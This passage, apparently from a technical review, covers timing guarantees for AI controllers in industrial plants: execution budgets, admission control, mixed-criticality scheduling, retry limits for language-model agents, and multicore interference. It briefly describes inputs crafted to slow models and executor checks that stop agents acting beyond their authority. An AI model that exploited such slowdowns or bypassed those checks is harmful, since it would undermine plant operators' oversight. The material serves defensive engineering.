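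Kirschner and colleagues multiplied two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices 100 times on each version of the processor. The eight-core version took a median of 4.33 seconds per matrix multiplication at its highest clock speed. The sixteen-core version needed fewer clock cycles but took 4.65 seconds because the larger design had to run at a lower clock speed. The times varied very little, and the remaining variation came from the main memory. Eight cores performed about 250 million individual multiplications a second, which is slow for modern hardware, but at that rate a fully connected control network with 160,000 parameters would take less than a millisecond. The team did not run a complete network or calculate a worst-case execution time, so the results are evidence that the design's timing is steady but do not yet provide a bound.

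The GPU-resident design keeps a fast commercial GPU but removes the main processor from the loop. Normally, the main processor starts every run on the GPU. In this design, it starts the GPU once, and the GPU then repeats a fixed loop of checking for new sensor data, running the network and writing the result. The design requires a fixed sequence of operations, memory reserved in advance, a locked clock speed and a fixed share of the GPU.

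In a test with a camera and a display, the longest delay from light entering the camera to the image appearing fell from 18.83 to 13.35 milliseconds, and jitter fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. With background programs running, the spread of run times stayed between 9 and 86 microseconds for all five networks tested, including the one that had stalled for 98 milliseconds. The loop's bookkeeping added at most about 13 microseconds per pass. These measurements come from particular machines, and the design does not control competition for memory inside the GPU.

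The response to a sensor reading can also take longer than the bound on one run. A reading that arrives just after the loop has checked for data may wait a whole pass before its own run starts, so the longest response takes nearly as long as two runs.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeServing*, shorten the run to fit the time left. They use *early exits*, small output stages placed after intermediate layers, so that a network can stop partway with a less accurate answer. Three image-recognition networks share one GPU. Before deployment, the researchers time each network at four exits and ten batch sizes, which gives a table of 120 entries. For each batch, the scheduler then picks the deepest exit that satisfies

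longest time already waited + time in the table ≤ deadline

Fewer than 1% of requests missed a 50-millisecond deadline at every load tested. When the system always ran the full networks, 15.19% were late at one of the heavier loads. Meeting the deadline reduced accuracy, from 76.75% under light load to 60.38% under heavy load. The bound is also soft, because the table holds the time within which 95% of runs finish.

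Although accuracy averaged 60%, the earliest exit was right only 7% to 8% of the time. In a control loop, a wrong answer may be worse than none, because a watchdog would not catch it. Engineers could remove the least accurate exits, but they would lose much of the benefit. When Cao and colleagues kept only the third exit and the full network, the 95th-percentile response time rose above 60 milliseconds under heavy load. For plant control, each exit would need its own accuracy tests, and control should pass to the fallback whenever the load requires an exit that failed them.

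### Spreading one run over several PLC scans

Most deployed PLCs use the scan cycle of the IEC 61131-3 standard, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026). *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which describes a tool for proving properties of PLC programs, gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 milliseconds. ICSML, a 2022 framework, made it possible to write neural networks in the standard's languages, so an ordinary PLC can run them without extra hardware. However, a network may still need more time than one scan allows.

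The solution is to do part of the calculation in each scan. Suppose a network needs 36 milliseconds, and a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan has 4 milliseconds to spare in each. The program can divide the network into nine parts, run one per scan and store the intermediate results in between. The answer is ready after 90 milliseconds, and the ordinary control logic, including a fallback controller, still runs every 10 milliseconds. The program also doesn't need to restart the scan-cycle monitor in the middle of a long calculation.

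Because each scan brings new inputs, the program must copy the sensor readings before part one and use that copy for all nine parts. Otherwise, later layers may combine measurements from different moments. The program should release the command only after the last part, so that no half-finished result reaches a valve. Every part needs its own time bound, and if one layer takes longer than 4 milliseconds, the engineers have to split it.

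Spreading the work means that each command relies on older data. A command based on a reading at time zero takes effect at 90 milliseconds and stays in force until the next command arrives at 180 milliseconds. This delay is acceptable for most temperature loops but may be too long for a fast pressure loop.

The scan structure also helps with verification. Because inputs stay constant during a scan, a tool can treat the program as a function that the PLC applies once per cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* uses this to prove properties for an unlimited number of scans. Such a proof could show, for example, that the program never releases a command before part nine.

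### A worked execution profile

Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, propose a profile supplied with each model as a short configuration file. They focus on robotics, in particular ROS 2, a widely used framework that passes messages between a robot's programs. They want the message-passing layer, called middleware, to enforce the profile because it can observe the model's outputs, computing time and network messages together. Their example is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movement commands.

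| Item in the profile | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0 to 1.5 metres a second |
| Turning speed | −1 to 1 radian a second |
| Longest inference time | 8 ms |
| Rate | 100 runs a second |
| Maximum staleness of an output | 5 ms |
| Largest message | 4,096 bytes |
| Transport deadline | 2 ms |
| Highest permitted score for unfamiliar input | 0.7 |
| Fallback | a named safety controller |

The share of the processor that the model needs is

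0.008 seconds × 100 runs a second = 0.8, or 80%

This leaves 2 milliseconds in every 10 for other work on the same processor. The next section explains how a computer tests whether that work fits.

The staleness limit is harder to reconcile with the other values. Lee and colleagues call for a freshness test on each output's timestamp but do not specify which moment the timestamp records. If staleness counts from the sensor reading, the age of a command on arrival can reach

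8 ms of inference + 2 ms of transport = 10 ms

which is twice the limit of 5. Even at the moment of sending, where the paper places its test, the command may already be 8 milliseconds old. The middleware could then reject every output of a model that never exceeded its time budget. To be consistent, the profile would need a staleness limit of at least 10 milliseconds plus the time for reading the sensor, or an inference limit of 3 milliseconds.

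If the staleness clock starts when the model produces its output, the limits are consistent, since a 2-millisecond transport fits within the 5-millisecond limit, but the test no longer detects old sensor data. A profile for plant control should therefore specify which event starts each clock.

The plant also keeps following a command until the next one arrives. In this example the next arrives up to 10 milliseconds later, so the plant can be acting on a reading 20 milliseconds old. At full speed, the robot travels 3 centimetres in that time.

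The example also omits the model version, input size and hardware, and the figure of 8 milliseconds means little without them. The middleware would enforce the declared limits but would not certify that they are right. Lee and colleagues leave that justification to others, and note that inference on learned models has no tight mathematical time bound. They propose a design but do not test it, so they have not measured how well the enforcement works or how much time the checks would take.

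Its main argument is still persuasive. Suppose a safety filter approves a steering command, but the model took too long to produce it. The filter records a safe command and the scheduler records a late task, but neither starts the fallback, even though the command may no longer be safe. The overrun therefore has to trigger the fallback, and Lee and colleagues want to build that link into the platform so that developers don't have to write it again for every robot.

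### Enforcing the budget

A budget timer starts with the run and triggers a response if the run has not finished when the budget expires. It can count elapsed time or processor time. Elapsed time is the right measure for protecting the deadline, because a program waiting for a GPU uses almost no processor time. A limit on processor time still helps protect the other programs on the machine.

Suppose a model has a budget of 8 milliseconds and a period of 10, and one run takes 13 milliseconds while all the others take the full 8. If the computer lets the run finish, the next one starts 3 milliseconds late and the one after that 1 millisecond late, so a single overrun makes three outputs late. If the computer aborts the run at 8 milliseconds, the plant loses one output and the next run starts on time. The computer can also let the run finish, discard its output and skip the run that should have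 started meanwhile. The plant then loses two outputs, but the software never has to stop in the middle of a calculation.

A run aborted halfway may leave partial results in memory or keep a lock that other programs need. A common precaution is to have the model write to a private area of memory and publish the result only when the run is complete. The model can also check the clock between layers and stop when its memory is in a consistent state. It may then exceed the budget by up to the time one layer takes to run, and engineers have to include that time in the bound.

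Aborting a calculation may be impossible on an accelerator such as a GPU, which does not normally interrupt work in progress. EdgeServing lets each batch finish before starting the next. In the GPU-resident design, the main processor can request a stop, but the GPU checks for the request only once per pass through its loop, so if a calculation hangs during a pass, the GPU never reaches the next check. The remaining options are to end the whole program or reset the GPU, after which the model has to load again.

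The budget timer should therefore run outside the accelerator and switch the plant to the fallback without waiting for the accelerator to stop. The system can discard the late output. Dividing the work into shorter blocks also helps, since the longest block determines how long a stop request has to wait.

### Inputs that slow a model down

If a model's computation time depends on its input, an attacker who can influence that input may be able to slow the model without causing errors in its output. Many early-exit networks, for example, stop once their confidence passes a threshold, so an ambiguous input can make them run every layer. Hardware that skips multiplications by zero does more work when an input contains few zeros. A detector that examines each candidate object separately takes longer on a crowded image, and some text can cause a language model to generate a very long answer. Ordinary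 events may also slow a model, such as a fault that sets off hundreds of alarms at once.

Fixed limits counter each of these. The system can resize or cut every input to one size, perform every multiplication whether or not it matters, and examine a fixed maximum number of candidates. In EdgeServing, the scheduler chooses the exit based on the queues and the clock, so a confusing image cannot make the model run longer. MultiVic requires the same data flow for every input, which rules out the same problem. For language models, the equivalent is a cap on input and output length.

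The bound has to cover the maximum amount of work that these limits allow. If engineers set the bound from typical inputs and abort longer runs, an attacker cannot delay the loop but can still deprive it of outputs, and so force the plant onto its fallback at will. When the largest permitted run fits within the deadline, no input can cause an overrun by adding work. Cutting an input may remove the alarm that matters, so the system should report each cut.

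### Budgets for language-model agents

A language-model *agent* works in a loop. It generates text, calls tools such as a database or a simulator, reads the results and repeats. In supervisory control, where it proposes new setpoints or procedures, it may also retry after a rejection. Limiting tokens alone does not bound the total time, because a tool may hang or the agent may retry indefinitely. Text generation, tool calls and retries therefore each need their own limit. The following values are illustrative.

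| Part of the work | Limit | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request and the tool results | 8,000 tokens | 5 s |
| Writing, including reasoning | 2,000 tokens at 20 ms each | 40 s |
| Tool calls | 3 calls of up to 10 s | 30 s |
| One attempt | | 75 s |
| First attempt and three retries | | 300 s |

An agent with these limits suits the simulated chemical plant described earlier, where decisions were at least 15 minutes apart. It would be a poor fit for a dispatch system that issues targets every five minutes, because four 75-second attempts would use the whole interval. The time per token depends on how busy the server is, so the system should enforce the 75-second limit with a clock as well as a token count.

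When a model reaches a limit before it finishes, the system should discard the partial answer, because a list of five valve changes that breaks off after the third may look like a valid list of three. The plant then keeps its current setpoints or moves to preset ones, and the system refers the decision to an operator. The plant has to be safe in that state until the operator responds.

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) sets out rules for retries in mobile network management, where an agent might propose switching off a radio cell to save energy. A separate program, the executor, checks each proposal and can approve it, reject it, gather more evidence or refer it to a person. A rejection comes with a machine-readable reason, such as reliance on old data or a value outside the permitted range.

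The original proposal and all its retries share a retry budget K. The executor evaluates a retry only if it makes progress, for instance because it repairs a field named in the rejection or because the network has changed since. After two consecutive retries without progress, the executor refers the matter to a person. Liu and colleagues show that under these rules

evaluations per proposal ≤ K + 1

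Each evaluation also has an enforced timeout, so with K = 3 and a timeout of 10 seconds, the executor would spend at most 40 seconds on one proposal. The rules guarantee that the process ends, but not that the proposal is approved, because a proposal that the network cannot safely carry out should be rejected or referred.

An offline test of the rules used 720 proposals in each of three groups. Scripted programs, not language models, generated the retries. The bounded method reached a safe approval for every repairable proposal within three evaluations. Resubmitting a proposal unchanged never succeeded, and the test stopped each attempt after 24 submissions. With K = 1, the bounded method still resolved 93% of the repairable proposals.

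The retry budget mattered most where no acceptable version of the proposal existed. In half of these cases, a program that read the reasons for rejection but had no retry budget was still trying after 24 submissions. The bounded method ended every case within two evaluations, half of them by referral to a person. It was slower on repairable proposals, with a median of 698 milliseconds against 498, because it waits between attempts.

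A separate experiment in an emulated radio network, where the controller was also a script, shows why a few retries are worth keeping. The executor rejected commands if the network's settings had changed since the commands were approved. When the controller waited for its next regular decision after a rejection, 77.3% of data transfers arrived on time. A single immediate retry raised this to 89.9% but increased the number of commands sent to the base station by about 6%.

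The bound covers the executor's work but not the time the agent takes between attempts. If the agent stops responding, the proposal stays open until its own deadline expires, so a watchdog on the agent is still necessary. These limits, and the wider guarantee that no proposal can bypass the executor's checks, hold only if every command from the agent to the equipment passes through the executor.

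These limits work only if an agent hands over the decision when it lacks the time, evidence or authority to act. A test that rewards only corrective actions would discourage such handovers. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing industrial advice that counts holding, checking further and escalating as valid actions. It assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend a step it has no authority to take.

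Each answer becomes a structured record, which has to pass five checks:

- The record is complete and refers to real equipment.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
- The answer addresses the relevant hazard or refers it upward.
- The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable, including those of any delay.

A record that fails any check is ineligible for an overall score, so a good explanation cannot compensate for an unsafe action. Eligible records receive a weighted score, in which physical consequences count for 30%. The authority check uses three levels: advice only, proposals for human approval, and independent action within fixed limits. A model's output cannot extend its authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

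The first release covers a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and a distillation column. One of the column's cases requires the model to escalate because it lacks the authority to act. The same team wrote both plant descriptions, and the engineering judgements in them still need outside review. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model and list evaluating models as a next step, so the framework does not yet provide evidence of how often language models escalate when they should.

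## Admission control: refusing work that would cause missed deadlines

A computer can miss deadlines even when every program on it stays within its execution bound, because the programs together may need more time than the processor has. Admission control adds up the processor time they need before it lets a new program start.

### Utilisation and the two classic tests

A task's *utilisation* is its execution time divided by its period, which is the share of the processor it needs. For a set of m tasks with execution times C and periods T, the total is

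U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ

Each C is the task's execution bound, which engineers obtain by analysis or measurement. The highest safe U depends on the rule the computer uses to choose the next task. Liu and Layland worked out the limit for two such rules in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973).

*Earliest deadline first* always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. Under this rule, every task meets its deadlines if and only if U is at most 1. If U is above 1, the tasks need more than 100% of the processor's time, so no rule can meet every deadline. Liu and Layland proved by contradiction that a U of at most 1 is sufficient. They supposed that a task missed a deadline although U was at most 1, and showed that the processor must have been busy without a break before the miss, with work due by that deadline. That work exceeded the time available,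 which is possible only if U is above 1.

Under *fixed priorities*, each task keeps the same rank, and a higher-ranked task interrupts a lower one. Liu and Layland proved that the best ranking puts tasks with shorter periods first, and that all deadlines are then safe if

U ≤ m(2^(1/m) − 1)

The limit is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.757 for four, and it approaches 0.69 as the number of tasks grows.

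Both tests assume a single processor that can interrupt any task immediately. They also assume that tasks start at constant intervals, do not wait for one another, have a known maximum execution time and must finish before they are next due to start. Liu and Layland called the constant intervals and constant execution times "perhaps the most important and least defensible" of their assumptions, and recommended them as a design goal for any task that needs a guarantee. Giving an AI model a fixed execution profile is a way to work toward that goal.

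### A worked example

The fixed-priority limit is what Davis (2013), in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling for Hard Real-Time Uniprocessor*, calls a *sufficient* test: every set that passes is safe, but a set that fails may be safe too. An *exact* test gives the right answer in both cases. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, describe one that calculates each task's longest response time r:

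r = C + the sum of ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all higher-priority tasks j

The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can start while the lower-priority task is unfinished. Because r appears on both sides of the equation, engineers start with a low value, calculate the right-hand side and repeat with the result until it stops changing. The set is safe if every r is within its task's deadline.

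Suppose one processor core runs a Simplex monitor, a fallback controller, an AI controller and a program that forecasts demand. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority.

| Task | Execution time | Period | Utilisation | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 ms | 10 ms | 0.10 | 1 ms |
| Fallback controller | 2 ms | 20 ms | 0.10 | 3 ms |
| AI controller | 8 ms | 20 ms | 0.40 | 12 ms |
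| Forecaster | 15 ms | 50 ms | 0.30 | 39 ms |
| Total | | | 0.90 | |

The total utilization of 0.90 is above the four-task limit of 0.757, so the simple fixed-priority test cannot approve this set. The exact calculation of the forecaster's worst-case response time rises from 15 to 27, 38 and then 39 milliseconds, where it stays. That is within the forecaster's 50-millisecond deadline, and the other three tasks also finish in time, so the computer can admit the whole set.

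Now suppose the plant's engineers want to install a new version of the AI model that needs 12 milliseconds of execution time. Utilisation would rise to 1.10, so admission control refuses the update whichever rule the computer uses. The model can take at most 10 milliseconds under earliest deadline first and 8.5 under fixed priorities.

Audsley and colleagues also cover two delays that the simpler tests leave out. First, a task may start late because it is waiting for a message. If the AI controller's sensor data may arrive up to 4 milliseconds late, two of the controller's runs can start only 16 milliseconds apart, and the forecaster's longest response time rises from 39 to 50 milliseconds, exactly its deadline. Second, a task may have to wait for a lock that a lower-priority task holds. The analysis adds the longest such wait to r, provided the operating system limits it. Mars Pathfinder's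 computer did not limit that wait until engineers switched on priority inheritance.

### Reservations

These calculations fail if a task runs longer than its declared time. In the example, a single AI run of 13 milliseconds instead of 8 can delay the forecaster past its deadline. A *reservation* prevents this by guaranteeing a task a share of the processor and limiting it to that share.

Linux offers reservations through the SCHED_DEADLINE scheduling policy, described in the kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling*. The policy combines earliest deadline first with a budgeting method called the *constant bandwidth server*. A developer declares a runtime, a deadline and a period, for instance 8, 20 and 20 milliseconds for the AI controller. The kernel subtracts the time the task uses from its runtime budget. When the budget runs out, the kernel suspends the task until its current deadline,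 then refills the budget and moves the deadline forward by one period.

An AI run that needs 13 milliseconds would therefore get 8, wait for the next period and finish the remaining 5 there. The forecaster still gets its full share, but the AI controller's answer is late and its next run has only 3 milliseconds left in that period. Because the reservation protects the other tasks but doesn't keep the AI controller's own runs on time, the controller still needs its budget timer and watchdog.

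Another rule applies when a task wakes up after waiting, for example for a GPU. Suppose the AI controller wakes with 7 milliseconds of budget left and 10 milliseconds until its deadline. Using all of that budget would take 70% of the processor over that interval, but the controller reserved only 40%. The kernel therefore gives it a full budget and a new deadline 20 milliseconds away. This too protects the other tasks, but it can make the controller miss its original deadline.

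By default, the kernel admits reservations only while their total stays below 95% of the processor, which leaves at least 5% for ordinary programs. It would accept the example set at 0.90 and refuse the update at 1.10. An administrator can turn the check off with a single setting, after which the kernel accepts any amount of work without any timing guarantee.

Even with the check on, two kinds of task set can pass it and still miss deadlines. In the first, tasks have deadlines shorter than their periods. Two tasks that each need 8 milliseconds in every 20 have a total utilisation of 0.8, but if both must finish within 10 milliseconds of a shared start, they need 16 milliseconds of work in 10. The exact test for such cases takes too long to run online, so the kernel does not run it and engineers have to do the analysis beforehand.

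The second involves tasks that can move between cores. In the documentation's example, one task needs a whole core, and each core also has to fit in a tiny task with a slightly earlier deadline. The tiny tasks run first and occupy every core, so the large task starts late and misses its deadline, although total utilisation is barely above 1. Assigning each task permanently to one core avoids the problem, because the single-core test then applies to each core separately.

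A networked controller needs more than processor time, and Lee and colleagues propose testing a model's computing time and network messages together.

### Dropping less critical work

Suppose static analysis gives the fallback controller in the example a cautious bound of 6 milliseconds, although it has never taken more than 2 in tests. Using the 6-millisecond bound brings utilisation to 1.10, so the tasks need more processor time than is available. They fit if the admission test uses 2 milliseconds instead, but then nobody can rule out an overrun by the most important controller in the plant.

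*Mixed-criticality scheduling*, which builds on a 2007 paper by Steve Vestal, uses both numbers. The computer normally plans with the optimistic times. If a critical task exceeds its optimistic time, the computer switches to a high-criticality mode, where it plans with the conservative times and drops or slows less critical tasks. In the example, it would drop the forecaster, so utilisation would be 0.80 even if the fallback took 6 milliseconds, and the AI controller would still answer within 16 milliseconds. The forecaster would run as long as no overrun occurred, which may be nearly all the time.

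In *Physics-Informed Mixed-Criticality Scheduling for F1Tenth Cars with Preemptable ROS 2 Executors*, Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues tested a variant on a small self-driving car. The car switched modes based on its surroundings, because it has to react faster in a narrow passage than in an open corridor. According to their models, the car had to react within 45 milliseconds to drive safely on a track. Running the driving task often enough to do this raised utilisation to 1.432, so the high-criticality mode dropped one dummy task and ran another less often. That reduced utilisation to 0.903, and the predicted longest reaction time was 41 milliseconds.

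The car never crashed in 20 runs with mode switching, but crashed four times in 20 runs without it. It made three emergency stops in each set. With so few runs, the difference in crashes could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.11). The researchers' statistical model, which simulated laps of a racetrack, supports the effect more strongly. It put the chance of a crash at 0.2% to 3.4% with switching and 48% to 68% without.

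The neural network occasionally exceeded its 15-millisecond bound, and most tasks had some reaction times above the predicted maximum. The switch also waits until no task is running or queued. That is acceptable when the car detects a narrow passage ahead, but an overloaded processor may never be idle, so the same mechanism could not reliably end an overload.

### Accelerators that cannot interrupt their work

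The tests so far depend on the processor being able to interrupt a task. If the four tasks in the example ran on an accelerator that finishes each calculation before starting the next, the monitor could wait 15 milliseconds for the forecaster to finish and miss its 10-millisecond deadline. Running the forecaster once an hour would lower utilisation to about 0.60, but the monitor could still miss its deadline.

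Davis also explains that when a running task cannot be interrupted, the only way to meet every deadline may be to leave the processor idle while work is waiting, because a more urgent task is about to arrive. If arrival times are not known in advance, no scheduler can always decide correctly when to wait.

An early form of admission control for AI models ran one model at a time and refused requests that would miss their deadlines. In *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) ran an image-recognition network alone on a data-centre GPU 11 million times. The 99.99th percentile of the running time was within 0.03% of the median. Running several copies at once raised throughput by up to 25% but made the slowest responses about 100 times slower.

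The Clockwork system has a central controller that gives each GPU one inference at a time. The controller knows which models are already in the GPU's memory and how long each takes to load and run. For the ResNet50 network, loading takes about 8 milliseconds and running takes about 3, so a request due in 10 milliseconds can succeed only if the model is already loaded. Otherwise, the controller cancels the request before any work begins. If a GPU falls behind schedule for some outside reason, it abandons the affected request and starts the next one on time.

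On recorded workloads from a production service, Clockwork met a 100-millisecond target for 99.9999% of requests. That rate is excellent for a web service, but an AI controller sending ten commands a second would still have almost one late or missing command a day. Clockwork also bases its predictions on past measurements instead of a worst-case bound.

Babaei (2025), in *DARIS*, runs several networks on one GPU at once to avoid the lost throughput. The DARIS scheduler splits the GPU into partitions and each network into stages, and more urgent work can take over between stages. High-priority tasks always have a share set aside, whether or not they are running. A low-priority job gets in only if

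utilisation of active low-priority jobs + utilisation of the new job < capacity − utilisation of all high-priority tasks

Otherwise the scheduler tries the other partitions, and if none has room, it rejects the job.

DARIS estimates a stage's execution time as the longest of its last five runs. This keeps the GPU busier than a cautious bound would, but it gives no guarantee. Actual times often exceeded the estimates in the configuration with the worst deadline record.

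Babaei tested the scheduler at 150% of full load and observed no missed high-priority deadlines. With the partitioning method that gave the highest throughput, fewer than 7% of accepted low-priority jobs were late, but that figure excludes rejected jobs. In the ResNet18 test, the tasks submitted 1,530 jobs a second and the GPU completed at most 1,158, so more than a third of the low-priority jobs never finished.

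In the standard design, high-priority tasks skip the admission test. In a further experiment, their missed deadlines rose sharply once they alone exceeded the GPU's capacity. Applying the admission test to them as well brought the misses back to zero, but meant refusing some high-priority jobs. Babaei recommends limiting high-priority work to half the full load.

### Checking a learned scheduler against a fixed schedule

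Neither Clockwork nor DARIS can guarantee that a critical task will always meet its deadline. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines such a guarantee with flexible use of the hardware. Its framework handles *hard* tasks, which must meet every deadline, and *soft* requests, which may be late or cancelled. It treats each network as a set of layers, some of which depend on the results of others, and runs the layers on several accelerators of different speeds.

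Tasks can miss deadlines here even when their total utilisation is below capacity. Three 6-millisecond jobs need 18 milliseconds in total, and two accelerators provide 20 in a 10-millisecond window, but one accelerator would have to run two of the jobs, which takes 12 milliseconds. The framework therefore admits a new hard task only if it can construct a timetable, the *reference schedule*, in which the new task and all previously admitted hard tasks meet their deadlines at their worst-case execution times. The timetable covers one full cycle of the tasks' periods, which would be 100 milliseconds for the four tasks in the example above, and then repeats.

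The reference schedule contains only hard tasks and leaves gaps. Every 5 milliseconds, a scheduler trained by trial and error proposes how to use the next stretch of time for both hard and soft work. Nobody has to trust this scheduler, because a simple program checks each proposal before it runs. For each accelerator, the program sets a *cut*, the first moment after the stretch when the reference schedule has no hard layer running there. No hard layer in the proposal may be unfinished when it reaches a cut, and the proposal must meet four conditions:

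- Every hard layer runs on a suitable accelerator, one at a time, after the layers whose results it needs.
- The final layers of hard tasks that finish before the cut meet their deadlines.
- Every hard layer that the reference schedule would have finished by the cut is finished in the proposal too.
- Where a finished layer feeds one still to come, it finishes before the reference schedule starts the later layer.

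If a condition fails, the system discards the proposed soft work and follows the reference schedule for that stretch. Suppose the cut is at 5 milliseconds, and the reference schedule finishes a hard layer at 3 milliseconds and starts the layer that depends on it at 6. The learned scheduler may run a soft request first and finish the hard layer at 5 milliseconds. If the soft request would delay that finish to 5.5 milliseconds, the system rejects the proposal.

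The safety proof shows that the system can always continue safely after accepting a proposal. After the cut, it can run all remaining hard layers at their original times in the reference schedule. The accelerators are free at those times because the proposal's hard layers finish by the cut and, by the third condition, all remaining layers start after it. The fourth condition ensures that their inputs are ready. The second condition ensures that layers finished early met their deadlines, and the rest meet theirs because the reference schedule does. The same argument applies to each new proposal, so hard tasks stay on time indefinitely.

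The check is sufficient but not exact, and can reject a harmless proposal. The loss is then limited to some soft work.

Blanco and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation of six accelerators of two designs, running four image-recognition and object-detection networks. Soft requests arrived every 40 milliseconds on average in one test and every 10 in the other. They put competing schedulers that lacked their own guarantee inside the same check, so that the comparison measured only how well each handled soft requests.

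| Average time between soft requests | Soft requests on time, new scheduler | Soft requests on time, best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 98.29% | 96.75% |
| 10 ms | 81.41% | 59.50% |

No admitted hard task missed a deadline while the admission check was active. Without the check, the learned scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines at the heavier load. For a controller that sends ten commands a second, a 0.2% miss rate would mean about 1,700 late commands a day. Even a well-trained scheduler therefore needs the check. The scheduler's calculation took at most 38 microseconds of every 5 milliseconds.

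The guarantee depends on correct worst-case times, but the simulation used measured times. The framework also has to cancel unfinished soft layers at the cut, so on an ordinary GPU those layers would have to be short enough to finish before the cut.

### The cost of cautious bounds

A cautious bound reserves time that a task seldom uses. If the AI controller in the example usually takes 5 milliseconds, its 8-millisecond bound leaves 15% of the processor reserved but unused in most cycles. Adding a 20% safety margin would raise the bound to 9.6 milliseconds and total utilisation to 0.98. The task set would then fail the fixed-priority analysis and exceed Linux's default limit, even though a typical cycle leaves a quarter of the processor free.

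A shorter, less certain bound would admit more work, as in DARIS, but it gives up the guarantee for every task that relies on it. Keeping the cautious bounds and letting other work use the spare time is safer. A Linux option lets a running task with a reservation use time that inactive tasks have reserved but do not need. Blanco and colleagues fill the spare time with soft requests that the system can cancel. In a plant, forecasts, reports and trial runs of new models can use this time, but a controller that must meet a deadline should not depend on it.

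### Choosing what to refuse

If the plant's engineers had installed the 12-millisecond AI version without an admission test, the effect would have depended on the scheduling rule. Under fixed priorities, the forecaster would get 4 milliseconds in every 20 when it needs 6, and would fall steadily further behind, while the other three tasks would stay on time. Under earliest deadline first, any of the four could be late, including the monitor, because tasks run in order of deadline regardless of importance.

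Refusing the new version keeps the old one running, which is usually the right default. Engineers who need the new version can free processor time for it. The table gives the results under fixed priorities.

| Change | Utilisation | Forecaster's longest response time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | No limit | Refuse |
| Run the new AI version every 30 ms | 0.90 | 50 ms of 50 | Admit, with no slack |
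| Run the forecaster every 100 ms | 0.95 | 79 ms of 100 | Admit |
| Remove the forecaster | 0.80 | Not applicable | Admit |

Slowing the forecaster is probably the best choice if the plant can use older forecasts, because the AI controller keeps its rate and the forecaster has time to spare. Slowing the AI controller leaves no spare time for late messages or switching between tasks.

When many AI controllers share one computer, the overall percentage of deadlines met can look acceptable even if the same controller is always refused. In the heavier test by Blanco and colleagues, a competing scheduler met 50.74% of soft deadlines overall, but it never served at least one client while serving others well. If each client were a pumping station, at least one station would have had no AI control throughout the test. The new scheduler met 62.05% of soft deadlines for its worst-served client, which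 was far better but still below the lowest target of 70%. Engineers therefore need to set a minimum for each controller as well as a target for the whole system.

Designers also need to decide in advance which work the computer will refuse first, because a burst of alarms can overload it just when operators most need the controllers to work.

### Reserving the fallback's share first

A fallback controller is easy to leave out of the calculation because the plant rarely uses its output. In the example, leaving it out would lower the total for the 12-millisecond AI version from 1.10 to exactly 1.00, and the set would pass the earliest-deadline-first test. The plant would then run normally until the AI controller first failed.

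The admission calculation should always include the worst-case processor demands of the fallback, the monitor and any software watchdog, even while the AI controller is running, and leave only the remaining time for AI work. The fallback may not be able to take over the AI controller's processor time when it is needed. A hung AI program may keep using its full share until another program stops it, and an overload may be the reason the AI controller failed. Without reserved time, the fallback would have to compete for the processor when the plant depends on it.

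Start-up order also matters because Linux applies its test when a program requests a reservation, so earlier requests can use up the available processor time. After a restart, an AI controller and a forecaster that load quickly could reserve so much that the kernel refuses the fallback's request. The start-up sequence should launch the monitor and the fallback first and confirm that both have their reservations before allowing any AI program to request one.

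## Isolation: keeping the AI from slowing its safeguards

A reservation guarantees that a program gets time on a processor core, but not how much work the core completes in that time. The cores on a chip usually share a cache (a small, fast memory), the main memory and the buses that connect them, as well as power and cooling. An AI controller on one core can therefore slow a watchdog program or a fallback controller on another.

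The operating system counts the time a core spends waiting for data as processor time. Suppose a fallback controller needs 2 milliseconds when it runs alone and has a reservation of 2 milliseconds in every 20. If competition for memory slows it by a factor of 1.5, it needs 3 milliseconds, runs out of budget and finishes in the next period. A larger reservation takes time from other tasks and helps only if engineers know the largest possible slowdown. In the four-task example used for admission control, a 2.25-fold slowdown of the fallback alone would raise utilisation from 0.90 to 1.025, so the tasks would no longer fit.

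*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) gives the usual measure of this effect:

slowdown = time with competing programs ÷ time alone

### How one core slows another

In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) ran a program on its own core of a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, while programs on the other three cores wrote continuously to main memory. The first program only read data, and that data was small enough to stay in the shared cache, yet it ran up to 346 times slower. With that slowdown, a 2-millisecond fallback would take about 0.7 seconds.

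Simulations pointed to a small buffer as the cause, where the cache holds changed data until main memory can accept it. When the buffer is full, the cache stops serving requests from any core, even for data it already holds.

The slowdown varied widely between boards and programs. The older Raspberry Pi 2 showed no significant slowdown under the same load. On the Pi 3, image-processing programs ran up to 81 times slower, but smaller benchmark programs ran at most 5.4 times slower, mainly because most of their data fitted in the core's private cache. A simple fallback controller may also slow down less for this reason.

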